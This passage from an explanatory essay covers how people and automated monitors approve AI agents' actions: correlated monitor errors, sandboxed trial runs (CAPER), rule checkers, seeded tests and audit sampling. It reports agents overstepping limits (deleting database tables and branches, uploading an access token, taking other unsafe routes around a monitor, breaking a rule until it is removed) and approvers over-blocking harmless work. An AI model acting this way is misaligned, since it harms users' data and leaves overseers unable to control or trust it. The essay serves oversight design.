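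The effect disappeared completely when experimenters asked people which item looked most like a target, instead of whether a target was present. But that question produces a suspect every time, even when there is no target. When other researchers added a second step, asking people to decide whether the suspect really was a target, the effect came back. An overseer could similarly ask an agent's user to pick the riskiest of 20 commands. The user would probably pick well, but would still have to decide whether to stop that command.

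### Acting on alarms and relaxing without them

Most overseers don't check every action. They have an approver to do that and must decide how far to trust it. This involves two separate habits, which Meyer called compliance and reliance in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alarm sounds and reliance as the tendency to do nothing while it stays quiet.

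When an approver blocks an agent's action, the block serves as the alarm. An overseer complies with the alarm when she leaves the action blocked, and she relies on the approver when she doesn't check the actions it allowed.

According to Meyer's analysis, an overseer's compliance with alarms should depend on how often alarms are right, and her reliance on silence should depend on how often silence is right. In the example with 10,000 actions, only about 17 of the critic's 57 blocks are right, while nearly all the actions it allows are harmless. Based on these frequencies alone, the overseer should doubt most blocks and trust nearly every approval, so her only reason to check approvals is the harm a wrong one could cause.

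Each wrong block holds up something she wanted, so after a few weeks she will have a good idea of how often blocks are mistaken. She can't learn how often approvals are mistaken in the same way. Suppose the critic stopped catching anything harmful. It would approve all 20 harmful actions, but 99.8% of the actions it allowed would still be harmless, compared with just under 100% before. Blocks would fall from 57 to 40, which she might well take for an improvement.

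In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) asked whether false alarms from imperfect warning systems are worse than misses. They found that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance.

| Error | Habit it ought to damage | Habits it damaged in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm (wrong block) | Compliance | Compliance and reliance |
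| Miss (wrong approval) | Reliance | Reliance |

Results vary between experiments, and in some, misses also lowered compliance slightly. But other research gives some support to the general finding that false alarms do more damage. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, cite earlier evidence that people use an aid less when it is prone to false alarms than when it is prone to misses, even when the errors look equally plausible. They tested one possible explanation, that people side with an aid whose bias matches their own, and found no such tendency.

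If this holds for agents, a critic's wrong blocks weaken trust in everything it does, including its correct blocks. Its wrong approvals would weaken reliance only once someone discovers them. In the kitchen, an owner who comes home to a dirty counter three times may switch the critic off.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes a system that takes control of an F-16 fighter when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The system had saved 13 pilots by the time the paper was written. In research on the system, one pilot thought a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and made it wait until after the point where a human pilot would have pulled up. They accepted a narrower margin for error so that pilots would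 leave the system on.

Users of Claude Code have reacted similarly to its permission requests. A request about a harmless command interrupts the user unnecessarily, like a false alarm, but it isn't a wrong block because the work continues as soon as she approves it. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a request. Most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

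People notice over-caution, but they don't necessarily correct it well. A user who is tired of approving one harmless test command could write a rule that allows only that command. Many instead write a rule that allows every program in the same language, including dangerous ones.

### When people can see both errors

It would be easy to conclude that people simply mind false alarms more than misses. A study of trains suggests otherwise.

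In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) showed people sequences of images from railway tracks and yards. Each image appeared beside a copy in which an AI had supposedly highlighted every person. Müller had actually placed the highlights by hand so that she could control the mistakes. In one of her experiments, 33 participants rated the AI from 0 to 100 after each sequence. Misses lowered their ratings more than false alarms did. The average rating was 95.1 when the AI was perfect, 78.8 when it highlighted an object that wasn't a person, and 65.3 when it missed someone.

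Part of the difference in ratings came from how dangerous the mistakes were. Participants gave the AI an average rating of 38.3 when it missed someone on the tracks just in front of the train, but 80.1 when the missed person was far away and off the tracks. Müller had told them that the AI could only detect people and couldn't judge risk, yet they still rated it lower for more dangerous misses. Almost none of the false alarms involved objects on the tracks. When she compared only mistakes beside the tracks, misses were rated lower than false alarms close to the train, but about the same at medium and long distances.

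Müller offers two reasons why her results differ from the earlier ones. If the aid misses a person on a railway, that person may die, whereas a false alarm may only delay a train. The aid's errors were also easy to see in her study, while most earlier studies used difficult tasks. In a difficult task, participants who fail to spot a target may never know that the aid missed it too, but they can investigate a false alarm and find nothing there. That would make false alarms look worse than they are, because participants would notice more of them.

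Like those earlier participants, an overseer of agents usually sees the critic's wrong blocks but few of its wrong approvals. If someone showed her both kinds of error side by side, as Müller did, she would probably judge the discarded starter more harshly than the uncleared plates. She may tolerate a lenient critic because she has seen few of its wrong approvals, not because she minds them less.

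This reading goes beyond what Müller measured, because her participants rated an AI they never had to depend on. A person may rate a system poorly and still use it because the alternative is more work. Even so, the study makes it hard to assume that false alarms always do the greater damage with people.

### When the approval comes with a reason

Both a language-model critic's wrong approval and an agent's request to a person may come with an explanation. A convincing explanation is weak evidence that an action is safe, but this would do little harm if readers gave it little weight.

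Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, summarises research suggesting that human overseers don't catch an AI's errors. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, and didn't help them tell good advice from bad. In 2025, Kim and colleagues found that language models' explanations likewise increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

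The form of the explanation mattered. In 2023, some of Bansal's team traced the problem to displays of how much each feature had counted towards the AI's answer. These displays gave readers nothing to check. Explanations that showed similar examples improved people's decisions. In Kim and colleagues' study, people were better at rejecting wrong answers when they could look up a source or notice that the explanation contradicted itself.

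Lumbroso argues from this that an agent's account of a decision should include the condition under which it would have decided differently. He gives the example of an agent that resolves a conflict between two versions of a file and reports that it kept the newer one. That report could be true, or it could be a way to avoid questions. If the agent adds that the older version still referred to a part of the program that no longer exists, somebody can check that reason. The agent could have invented it, but a check could then show that it is false.

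For the kitchen robot, a useful explanation might be "I would keep this jar if anyone had fed it in the past week". The owner would know at once what was in it. "This food shows signs of spoilage and poses a health risk" sounds more careful but gives her much less useful information. Lumbroso's evidence for the proposal is mainly projects in which he supervised AI systems himself, and he presents these as illustrations. They don't show whether hurried users would check the conditions or just find the longer explanation more reassuring.

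Another possible remedy is for the overseer to decide before she sees the critic's verdict or reasons. The critic then can't influence her first decision, and she could look more closely wherever they disagree. It is unclear how well this works for approving an agent's actions, but at best it restores her unaided judgement. Anthropic's testers had no critic's verdict to influence them, and they still approved 86% of the dangerous commands. Deciding first therefore makes most sense for the few decisions, such as plans, where people already pay attention.

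## Can a second automated monitor catch what the first approved?

People who check an agent's actions one by one let most of the dangerous ones through, so an overseer might give the job to a second model, which doesn't get bored after fifty harmless requests. In the kitchen, a second critic would review every proposal the first approved, and the robot would act only if both approved. How much this helps depends on the second critic's accuracy and on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

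### Why the miss rates don't simply multiply

Anthropic found that its critic missed 17% of harmful actions. If a second monitor had the same miss rate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, it would miss 17% of the harmful actions the first approved. Together they would miss 0.17 × 0.17, or 2.9%, of all harmful actions.

If the same actions tend to fool both, they miss more. Write p for the miss rate of each monitor and ρ (rho) for the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both monitors always miss the same actions. For two yes-or-no events that each have probability p, the definition of correlation is

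ρ = (P(both miss) − p²) ÷ (p(1 − p))

Rearranging it gives the joint miss rate:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at 0.17 and ρ at 0.7, the joint rate is 0.029 + 0.099, or about 12.8%. Dividing the joint rate by p gives the share of the first monitor's wrong approvals that the second also misses, so the share it catches is (1 − p)(1 − ρ).

| Correlation ρ | Both miss | First monitor's wrong approvals that the second catches |
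|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 83% |
| 0.4 | 8.5% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 12.8% | 25% |
| 0.95 | 16.3% | 4% |

These figures are illustrative. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, and the values of ρ were assumed rather than measured for that critic and a partner.

The second monitor also adds wrong blocks. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, the first critic makes three or four wrong approvals and about 40 wrong blocks. A second critic with the same error rates and a ρ of 0.7 for both types of error would stop about one of the wrong approvals and add about 12 wrong blocks, which the owner would notice.

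### How similar are the errors of different judges?

The simplest second monitor is the same model, asked again. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) repeatedly asked individual models which of two answers was better, with some randomness in the models' word choice. On one difficult set of 419 pairs, the correlation between errors in a model's repeated judgments was 0.944–0.972 for judges from the Qwen3 family and 0.664–0.706 for those from the MiniMax family. A majority vote of five samples from the smallest Qwen3 model was right 48.2% of the time, versus 46.3% for a single vote.

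Those correlations come from judging answers, not from agent safety, so they can't be used in the formula to predict how an approval system will perform. But they make it doubtful that asking the same critic twice would help much. Juries that mixed different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

Buying the second model from another company may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more similar errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the two have no publicly stated connection. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) gives a typical figure from the same line of research: when two models on one leaderboard both erred, they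 chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

These are mostly multiple-choice questions, where two models can choose different wrong answers. An approver can be wrong about a harmful action only by allowing it, so the important figure is how often both models are wrong at once. Agreement among wrong answers doesn't measure that, but it does suggest that the errors have common causes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of judge. It lists shared training and unstated conventions among the possible causes, but its data couldn't separate them.

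### Two critics, or a critic and a list of patterns

The closest evidence on approvers comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested four language-model judges and a set of 174 fixed rules on 1,119 labelled agent actions. The approvers should have blocked 560 of these. Each rule was a text pattern that matches particular wording in the proposed action.

| Pair | Missed alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
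|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| One judge and the patterns | 10.5% and 13.4% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The formula gives a ρ of about 0.43 for the two judges, so the second judge missed about half of what the first had missed. The patterns were less accurate than a judge when tested alone, but they caught nearly nine-tenths of one judge's misses. An overseer who picked the second monitor by its own miss rate would therefore have picked another judge, even though the patterns were the better choice.

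Yang also tried adding a fourth check, either a set of patterns or another judge, to panels of three judges. Counting escalations to a person as misses, the patterns caught 17–28 harmful actions that all three judges had missed, depending on the panel, while another judge caught 0–13. If escalations count as catches, the ranges are 3–22 and 0–21, and most of the patterns' advantage disappears. A larger set of patterns missed a fifth fewer harmful actions when tested alone but added nothing to the panels, because the judges had already caught the additional harmful actions it detected.

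A text pattern matches a command regardless of how reasonable it sounds, which is probably one reason it fails on different actions than a language model does. Judges may fail on the same actions because they share a weakness, or because some actions are hard for any judge. Yang attributes between 31.8% and 61.8% of this overlap to difficulty, depending on the method, and concludes that the data can't settle the question.

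The patterns also had an advantage on two of the three collections of actions, because their developers had tuned them on one and patched gaps that another exposed. On the third, which covered unfamiliar areas such as cloud accounts, the patterns missed 52.9% of the harmful actions, and their misses overlapped more with the judges'. The study did not include an adversary who adapted to the rules.

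### Evidence that the first monitor didn't have

All of Yang's approvers read the same text of the proposed action. If the robot calls the starter "spoiled food" in its proposal, a second critic that reads the proposal has the same false information as the first. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, therefore recommends counting the independent sources behind an approval instead of the votes for it.

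A second monitor with its own evidence should also reach its verdict without seeing the first monitor's verdict. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) argues that when doctors use language models, a second reasoner reduces error only to the extent that it fails differently from the first, and that this independence weakens when one defers to the other. A second monitor that reads the first one's rationale could lose its independence in the same way.

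For a programming agent, the most useful extra evidence is often what a command actually does. The build command described earlier is harmless in one workspace but deletes the source code in another. A second critic that reads only the command could tell the two cases apart no better than the first critic could.

Wu and colleagues built an approval system called CAPER (October 2026) that tries the command before deciding:

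1. CAPER takes a snapshot of the sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network disconnected, records what the command does, and holds back the output so that the agent can't act on it yet.
3. It condenses the recording into a short report of lasting changes to files, attempted connections, output, and any reading of passwords or keys. The median report is 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw recording.
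4. A language model reads the report alongside the user's task, the conversation and the command, then returns "allow" or "block" with a brief reason.
5. If the verdict is "allow", CAPER keeps the changes and releases the output. If it is "block", CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so the agent can try something safer.

In the build example, the report would list the deleted source files, and the critic could block the command in that workspace while allowing it in the other. In one recorded case, a user asked for a database migration, and Claude Code's auto mode allowed a command that also deleted three tables. CAPER's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the critic blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration.

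Wu and colleagues compared CAPER with six existing systems on two sets of tasks. One set was 682 tasks from *SABER* (2026), which places agents in realistic software projects and judges each finished run by the agent's actions and the state of the workspace. In these tasks, a legitimate request leads to harm if the agent carries it out carelessly. Harm occurred in 6.7% of them with CAPER, 14.8–21.2% with the other systems, and 19.7% with no approver. Most of the existing systems therefore helped only a little.

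The other set, YoloFS-Ext, extends tasks written for YoloFS, a file system for agents described in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). In each of the 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does the job but also destroys a file the user didn't mention. CAPER let harm through in 7.8% of these tasks, compared with 35.3–94.1% for the six systems and 71.6% without an approver. The worst of the six blocked 39% of all commands the agent proposed but stopped the harmful one in only 8.8% of tasks. It may have kept the agent from inspecting the tools before running them.

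The 35.3% figure was for YoloFS. It records the same file changes as CAPER, but it shows them to the agent after the command has run and leaves the agent to undo them. In 36 of the 102 runs, the agent undid nothing, and 33 of those runs ended in harm. YoloFS is designed for a person to review the changes before they become final, but the comparison left out that review. Evidence of harm was therefore more useful when a separate judge saw it before the changes took effect.

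### Matched safe twins

An approver can achieve a low harm rate by blocking nearly everything. To detect this, Wu and colleagues gave each dangerous task in YoloFS-Ext a safe twin with the same request, command and files, except that the tool's code is harmless. Blocking the command avoids a wrong approval in the dangerous task but counts as a wrong block in the twin.

The pairs measure how well an approver tells the two tasks apart, as well as its two error rates. An approver that receives only the request and the command gets the same input in both tasks, so it should block both about equally often. Its miss rate and false-block rate then add up to about 100%, and making it stricter lowers the first only by raising the second by about as much.

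| Approver | Blocked the harmful command | Blocked the same command in the safe twin |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0% |
| CARE | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| TS-Guard | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| CAPER | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Without its report of effects, CAPER's own critic reduced harm on the dangerous tasks to 17.6%, but much of this reduction came from blocking indiscriminately, as it also blocked 61.8% of the twins. A test on the dangerous tasks alone would have made it look like a reasonably good approver.

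The auto mode in this comparison used an OpenAI model as its critic, so the 3.9% isn't a fair measure of the product Anthropic sells. In a better comparison, CAPER replaced auto mode's critic inside Claude Code, while the agent and the critic's model stayed the same. Harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on YoloFS-Ext and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER.

A capable model still has to read the report. With a weaker model as critic, the report cut wrong blocks of the twins from 53.9% to 4.9% but didn't reduce harm, which was 25.5% without the report and 33.3% with it.

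### What a trial run can't settle

Restoring a snapshot undoes only changes inside the sandbox. It can't take back a password that a command has sent to another computer, so CAPER disconnects the network and reports attempted connections. CAPER checks only typed commands and leaves file edits, where the changes are explicit, to the agent's existing safeguards.

Each system attempted each task only once, so the percentages are rough. The 1.0% of twins wrongly blocked is one of 102, and the true rate could be as high as about 5%. CAPER's lead on YoloFS-Ext is much too large to be chance, although CAPER's developers built that test and corrected errors in SABER's scoring. Under the original scoring, CAPER's harm rate on SABER was 9.0%, compared with 16.0–23.4% for the other systems. CAPER also runs each command only once before deciding, and a tool that depends on the time or on chance could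 behave differently later.

Wu and colleagues tested CAPER as a replacement for other approvers, not as a second check after them, so we can't tell from these results how often CAPER and a text-reading critic would miss the same action. If an action needed approval from both, the pair should miss no more than CAPER does alone. The sandbox that supplied the extra evidence added about half a second to each command that CAPER allowed, and the total cost per task rose from 1.7 to 1.9 US cents.

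A household robot can't throw out the starter, look at the result and then restore the kitchen from a snapshot, so it would have to predict the effects. When Wu and colleagues had a model use the files involved to predict what a command would do, harm on YoloFS-Ext fell to 3.9%, but the critic again blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. The predictions made the critic more cautious but didn't help it tell which commands were harmful.

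### Symbolic checks for robots and planners

For robots, the second monitor can instead be a program that checks each step of a plan against formal rules. The program uses no language model when it makes a decision, so it is unlikely to share a critic's errors.

Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, wrote such a checker for household robots in about 250 lines of code. It tracks facts such as where the robot is, what it has found, what it is holding and what is open. Each type of action has preconditions. For example, the robot must have located an object and have an empty hand before picking it up, and must open a container before putting anything inside. If a step breaks a rule, the checker blocks the step and reports which rule it broke, and the planner rewrites only the part of the plan that failed.

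In simulated homes, the checker stopped 206 such steps across 38 tasks and four language models. The share of steps that the simulator accepted rose by 10.7 percentage points for a planner with no other safeguards. Planners that already had some structure gained less, and those gains could be due to chance. Checking a whole plan took about 0.008 milliseconds.

Bui and colleagues call the blocked steps unsafe, but their rules test whether the robot can perform an action, not whether anyone wants it to. A plan to discard the starter would pass if the robot had found the jar, had a free hand and had opened the bin. On an outside benchmark, the checker removed redundant steps without making the plans better at achieving their goals.

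*LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) uses a language model as a critic that reads completed runs and proposes new rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold over time. One rule for the game Minecraft forbids crafting a wooden pickaxe when the agent already has one. A program checks every later action and reports any broken rule to the agent. On 100 simulated household tasks, the completion rate rose from 47% to 72%.

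The critic builds these rules out of simple statements such as "the rag is soaked" or "the plate is inside the box", so no rule can protect a living culture if the vocabulary has no term for one. Gokhale and colleagues found that their most common failures on household tasks came from statements that weren't expressive enough. An impact penalty that uses random auxiliary rewards has the same problem.

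Translating people's requirements into formal language also introduces errors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8–34.2% of language models' translations into a planning language kept the original meaning. In another study, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but agents found other unsafe routes and in most settings completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The reviewers rate the certainty of most such findings as very low because each rests on one or two studies.

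When a rule blocks an action, the overseer gets a better record than when a critic blocks it. She can look up the rule, check whether it applied and count how often it stops the agent, whereas a critic's rationale may leave out what caused the verdict. But in both systems the message normally goes to the agent, which changes its plan, so the overseer sees only the finished task unless she reads the log.

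Gokhale and colleagues also remove any rule that the agent breaks more than a set number of times, so that a bad rule doesn't leave it stuck. Most of their rules prevent wasted effort, so removing one does little harm. But if a rule protected something valuable, the same policy would let an agent get rid of it by breaking it repeatedly. The overseer would see the blocks stop and the work resume, and could easily conclude that the problem had gone away.

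When no rule applies, a symbolic checker gives no more warning than a critic does. It returns "no violation" for both the starter and mouldy jam. But people can read its rules in advance and see that none of them covers food the owner wants to keep. They can't inspect a language model for such a gap in the same way.

### When both monitors lack the same fact

Two monitors' misses can be highly correlated even if the monitors reason differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each monitor misses 170 out of 1,000 harmful actions. In 120 cases, the harm depends on a fact that neither monitor has, and both approve. Each also misses 50 of the other 880, but these misses are independent, so only about three overlap. In total, about 123 harmful actions, or 12.3%, get past both monitors, nearly as many as with a ρ of 0.7. A third monitor that also lacked the fact would still miss the same 120.

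Some missing facts are easy to supply. If an agent is about to cancel a computing job that may belong to a colleague, a monitor can look up the owner. If nobody knows what a build command deletes, a monitor can run it in a sandbox. A second monitor is most useful in these cases, provided it runs these checks rather than just rereading the request.

The user's intentions are harder to determine. In YoloFS-Ext, the request never concerned the damaged file, so a critic needed to know very little about the user. CAPER's critic did best there when it saw only the command and the report, not the request or the conversation, letting harm through in 1.0% of the dangerous tasks and blocking no twins. SABER includes cases where the user's intentions matter more. When CAPER replaced auto mode's critic inside Claude Code, harm fell from 18.5% to 2.2% in the tasks about leaked information but rose from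 13.0% to 18.2% in the tasks about destroyed data. The rise amounts to about four tasks and may be chance, or it may have happened because a report can show that records will disappear but not whether the user wanted to keep them.

The owner's sourdough starter and a forgotten jar of fermenting batter are both grey, sour and bubbling. They differ only in that she wants to keep the starter. A camera, a rulebook and a perfect simulation of the kitchen would give the same result for both, so the monitors can save the starter only by also saving the batter. If she labels the starter's jar, even the first monitor might get it right.

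## How can an overseer find approvals that were wrong?

Every monitor will miss some harmful actions, so an overseer also has to look for wrong approvals after the fact. She can search the list of actions the approver blocked and the list of actions it allowed.

To see how the lists differ, suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, and the approver misses 17% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. Anthropic measured these two error rates for its critic.

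| | Harmful | Harmless | Total | Share of entries that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 83 | about 400 | about 483 | about 5 in 6 |
| Allowed | 17 | about 99,500 | about 99,517 | about 1 in 5,850 |

At a minute per entry, the overseer could read every block in a working day, and she would find that most were mistakes. Reading the approvals would take her most of a year, and she would find at most 17 mistakes. If she spends her time where she finds the most errors, she will learn a lot about over-caution but almost nothing about wrong approvals.

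She can get part of the miss rate from the blocks. If W is the number of wrong approvals, the miss rate is W ÷ (W + 83), where 83 is the number of correct blocks. She can count those in a day, but W is hard to find.

### Reading approvals at random

The chance that a random sample of n approvals includes at least one wrong one is about

1 − (1 − w)ⁿ

where w is the share of approvals that are wrong, here 17 ÷ 99,517, or 0.017%. For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3 ÷ w, which is roughly 17,500. (An auditor who never draws the same entry twice needs somewhat fewer, about 16,100.) That is more than seven weeks of full-time reading, and it would turn up three wrong approvals on average.

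This assumes that the auditor recognises every wrong approval she reads. If her chance of recognising each one were only 13.6%, the rate at which the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command, she could read the entire list and still have an 8% chance of finding none.

A much smaller audit is feasible, but finding no mistakes in it is very weak evidence that the approver is working. A sample of 300 approvals has a 95% chance of containing no mistakes if the approver is working as assumed, and still a 74% chance if it has broken down and is allowing every harmful action.

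### Reading the approvals that could do lasting harm

The overseer can do much better if she has some idea where the wrong approvals are. Suppose that 2% of approvals are for actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting stored data or sending a file outside the company, and that these include 15 of the 17 wrong ones. She then has about 1,990 approvals to check, and about one in 133 is wrong. Auditing about 400 of them gives her a 95% chance of including a wrong approval. If she reads all 1,990, she will see all 15, for about a ninth of the work of the random audit.

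Past incidents are a reasonable guide to which actions belong in the 2%. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. In one case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on a remote server. In another, an agent tried to alter the structure of a production database. Most people would think to include actions like these. But an agent also uploaded an engineer's access token to one of the company's own computing clusters. A list based on deletion and external transfers would leave this out, because the upload destroyed nothing and sent nothing outside the company.

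Two wrong approvals remain among the other 97,500 or so. The overseer would have to read about 76,000 entries to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the two. She also could not easily confirm that there are only two. If she read 1,000 of these approvals at random and found no mistakes, the usual 95% upper limit would still be about 290 wrong approvals.

Sorting the approvals can also repeat the approver's mistake. If a program sorts commands by their text, the build command described earlier will go into the pile that nobody reads, even in a project where it deletes the source code. The kitchen robot's "discard spoiled food" would probably go there too, since the owner can take a jar back out of the bin for a day or two.

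Some actions never reach the critic. In auto mode, these include reading files, running commands that match the user's own narrow rules, and making the project edits mentioned earlier. Anthropic relies on version control, which keeps earlier copies of files, to make those edits reviewable. An overseer therefore needs to audit a record of everything the agent did, not only the actions the critic judged.

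### Planting known harmful actions

An overseer can run a seeded test, in which she slips a known harmful action, made safe to run, into the normal stream and sees whether the approver stops it. This way she doesn't have to search for rare harmful actions. Anthropic's tester study used dangerous commands to test people this way. In the kitchen example, the owner could put out a decoy jar of flour paste and have the robot propose to throw it away.

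The overseer knows that every seeded action is harmful, so she can use all of them to estimate the miss rate. If an approver allowed 17 out of 100 seeded actions, she could estimate that its true miss rate for actions of that kind was between 11% and 26%. With 1,000 seeded actions and the same share allowed, the range would shrink to about 15–19%. Seeded tests also expose a breakdown quickly. An approver working normally, with a 17% miss rate, would allow three independent seeded actions in a row only about once in 200 tries, so three misses in a row are strong evidence that something is wrong.

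Many airports test their baggage screeners with a system called threat image projection, which adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1–4% of bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system shows whether it had added one. If it had, she examines the bag's image again without the added threat; otherwise, staff search the bag. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

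Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. To check whether screeners' scores on these images measured anything useful, they compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

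However, the scores on projected images overstated how well screeners did. In the covert tests they found 79% of the items, a lower rate than on projected images. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who catches 90% of projected threats will probably catch fewer than 90% of real ones. An overseer should likewise expect a critic to do better on seeded tests than on real cases. She may still be able to use seeded tests to learn which of two critics is better, or whether one has got worse, even when they understate how much harm gets through.

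Reliable comparisons take many tests. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. Reaching 0.7, a common minimum for a rough comparison, took roughly 100 projected images per screener. They recommend at least 0.8 before a score affects someone's job, and reaching that took 159 to 324 images, depending on the period. Similarly, if one version of a critic misses 17% of seeded actions and another misses 12%, an overseer can't reliably tell which is better by testing each on a hundred.

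Seeded tests can also become less informative over time. The airport screeners' average score rose over the four years, until so many scored near the top that the images no longer distinguished well between them. The screeners may have become more skilled or come to recognise the images, but the data couldn't show which. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Buser and colleagues suggest replacing more, starting with the easiest, when the average score approaches 90%. A critic's builders could create the same problem by adjusting its instructions until it passed a fixed set of tests.

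A planted threat may also look artificial, which can make it easier to spot. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 600 projected images to 83 screeners who had not taken part in earlier work on the problem. About one image in six looked artificial. In some, a bomb seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, which made no measurable difference to detection. In others, the threat lay at an odd angle to everything around it, which made it easier to spot. The effect was small, as the airport's miss rate on projected threats would have been an estimated 12.8% without these badly aligned images, instead of 11.7%.

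A seeded command could stand out in an agent's session because it is unrelated to the user's task or names a folder that doesn't exist. The best sources are probably real sessions, with the harmful step altered as little as possible. The overseer also needs harmless versions of the same actions, like the safe twins described earlier.

### Harms that nobody thought to plant

However realistic they are, seeded tests measure only the harms that the tester thought of. Each of the airport's two image sets showed around 250 objects, mostly bombs, from four angles each. If someone invents a weapon that looks like none of these, the screeners' scores won't change.

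*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends a large set of images that represents the items screeners have to find. Airports can attempt this because they have a list of prohibited items, but an agent's overseer has no such list. Whether an action is harmful can depend on whose job it cancels or what the user meant by "clean up", and an overseer can't draw a representative sample of harms she hasn't imagined.

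Suppose half of all harmful actions are of kinds the tester included, and the critic misses 5% of those but 29% of the others. Its overall miss rate is 17%, but the seeded tests will measure 5%. If the builders then improve the critic only on the kinds the tester included, the measured rate will approach zero, but the overall rate can't fall below 14.5%.

Random audits are useful here despite their low yield, because they don't depend on anyone's list. Reports from people outside the project, such as a colleague whose job has disappeared, are also useful. Airports use covert tests partly because projected images test only how well screeners read X-rays, while a smuggler also has to get past bag searches and pat-downs. An overseer could likewise have outsiders give the agent difficult tasks in an isolated copy of its workplace and examine everything that happened, including the actions that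 bypassed the critic.

### How often to test

An approver can also stop working altogether, a problem engineers have long dealt with in other protective equipment. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, a failure is dangerous if it stops a protective device from acting when it should. The standard distinguishes dangerous failures that the system's own diagnostics detect from those that remain undetected until someone tests the device or an emergency occurs.

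A critic's crash is usually easy to detect because the software that called it gets no answer. But if an update accidentally deletes the critic's list of things to block, the critic still returns properly formed verdicts, so without a test, nobody has much reason to suspect a fault.

Let r be the rate of undetected dangerous failures and T the time between tests, and assume that each test finds any failure and that somebody repairs it immediately. At time t after a test, the chance that the device has failed is about rt, as long as this number is small. It rises steadily from zero just after one test to rT just before the next, so on average

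chance of being in a failed state ≈ rT ÷ 2

Suppose careless updates disable a critic once every two years on average, so r is 0.5 per year, and the overseer runs a batch of seeded tests every three months. The critic will be disabled for about 0.5 × 0.25 ÷ 2, or 6%, of the time. If the 100,000 actions in the example were a year's work, about six of the 100 harmful ones would arrive while it was disabled. Weekly tests would reduce the disabled time to about 0.5%.

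No testing schedule would reduce the 17 harmful actions that a working critic misses. The formula describes a device, such as a valve, that works until it jams at some random moment. It doesn't fit a critic that misreads consent, which judges one action correctly and the next one wrongly, and may make the same mistake on similar actions all year. IEC 61508 deals separately with faults built into a design, mainly by requiring careful development and checking.

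Tests of a critic are also less complete than tests of a valve, which can often make the valve perform the same movement that an emergency would require. Suppose that weekly seeded tests can reveal only 80% of the ways in which the critic might break down, and that the other 20% come to light at a yearly review. The average chance of being in a failed state is then

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 25% = 5.4%

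where the 25% is 0.5 × 1 ÷ 2, for a test interval of one year. Nearly all of the 5.4% comes from failures that the weekly tests can't reveal, so running the same tests every day would barely help. The overseer would gain much more from widening the tests. She should also run them whenever someone changes the critic's model, its instructions or the agent's tools, because breakdowns are more likely then than on an ordinary Tuesday.

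### Correcting a model's audit

An overseer who can't read 17,500 approvals could have a language model read all 99,517. It will make mistakes too, and she can't simply count the approvals that it flags. She needs two facts about this judge:

- sensitivity (Se) = the share of wrong approvals that the judge flags
- specificity (Sp) = the share of right approvals that the judge leaves unflagged

If w is again the share of approvals that are wrong, the share that the judge flags, f, has two parts, its correct flags and its false alarms:

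f = Se × w + (1 − Sp) × (1 − w)

Solving for w gives the correction:

w = (f + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

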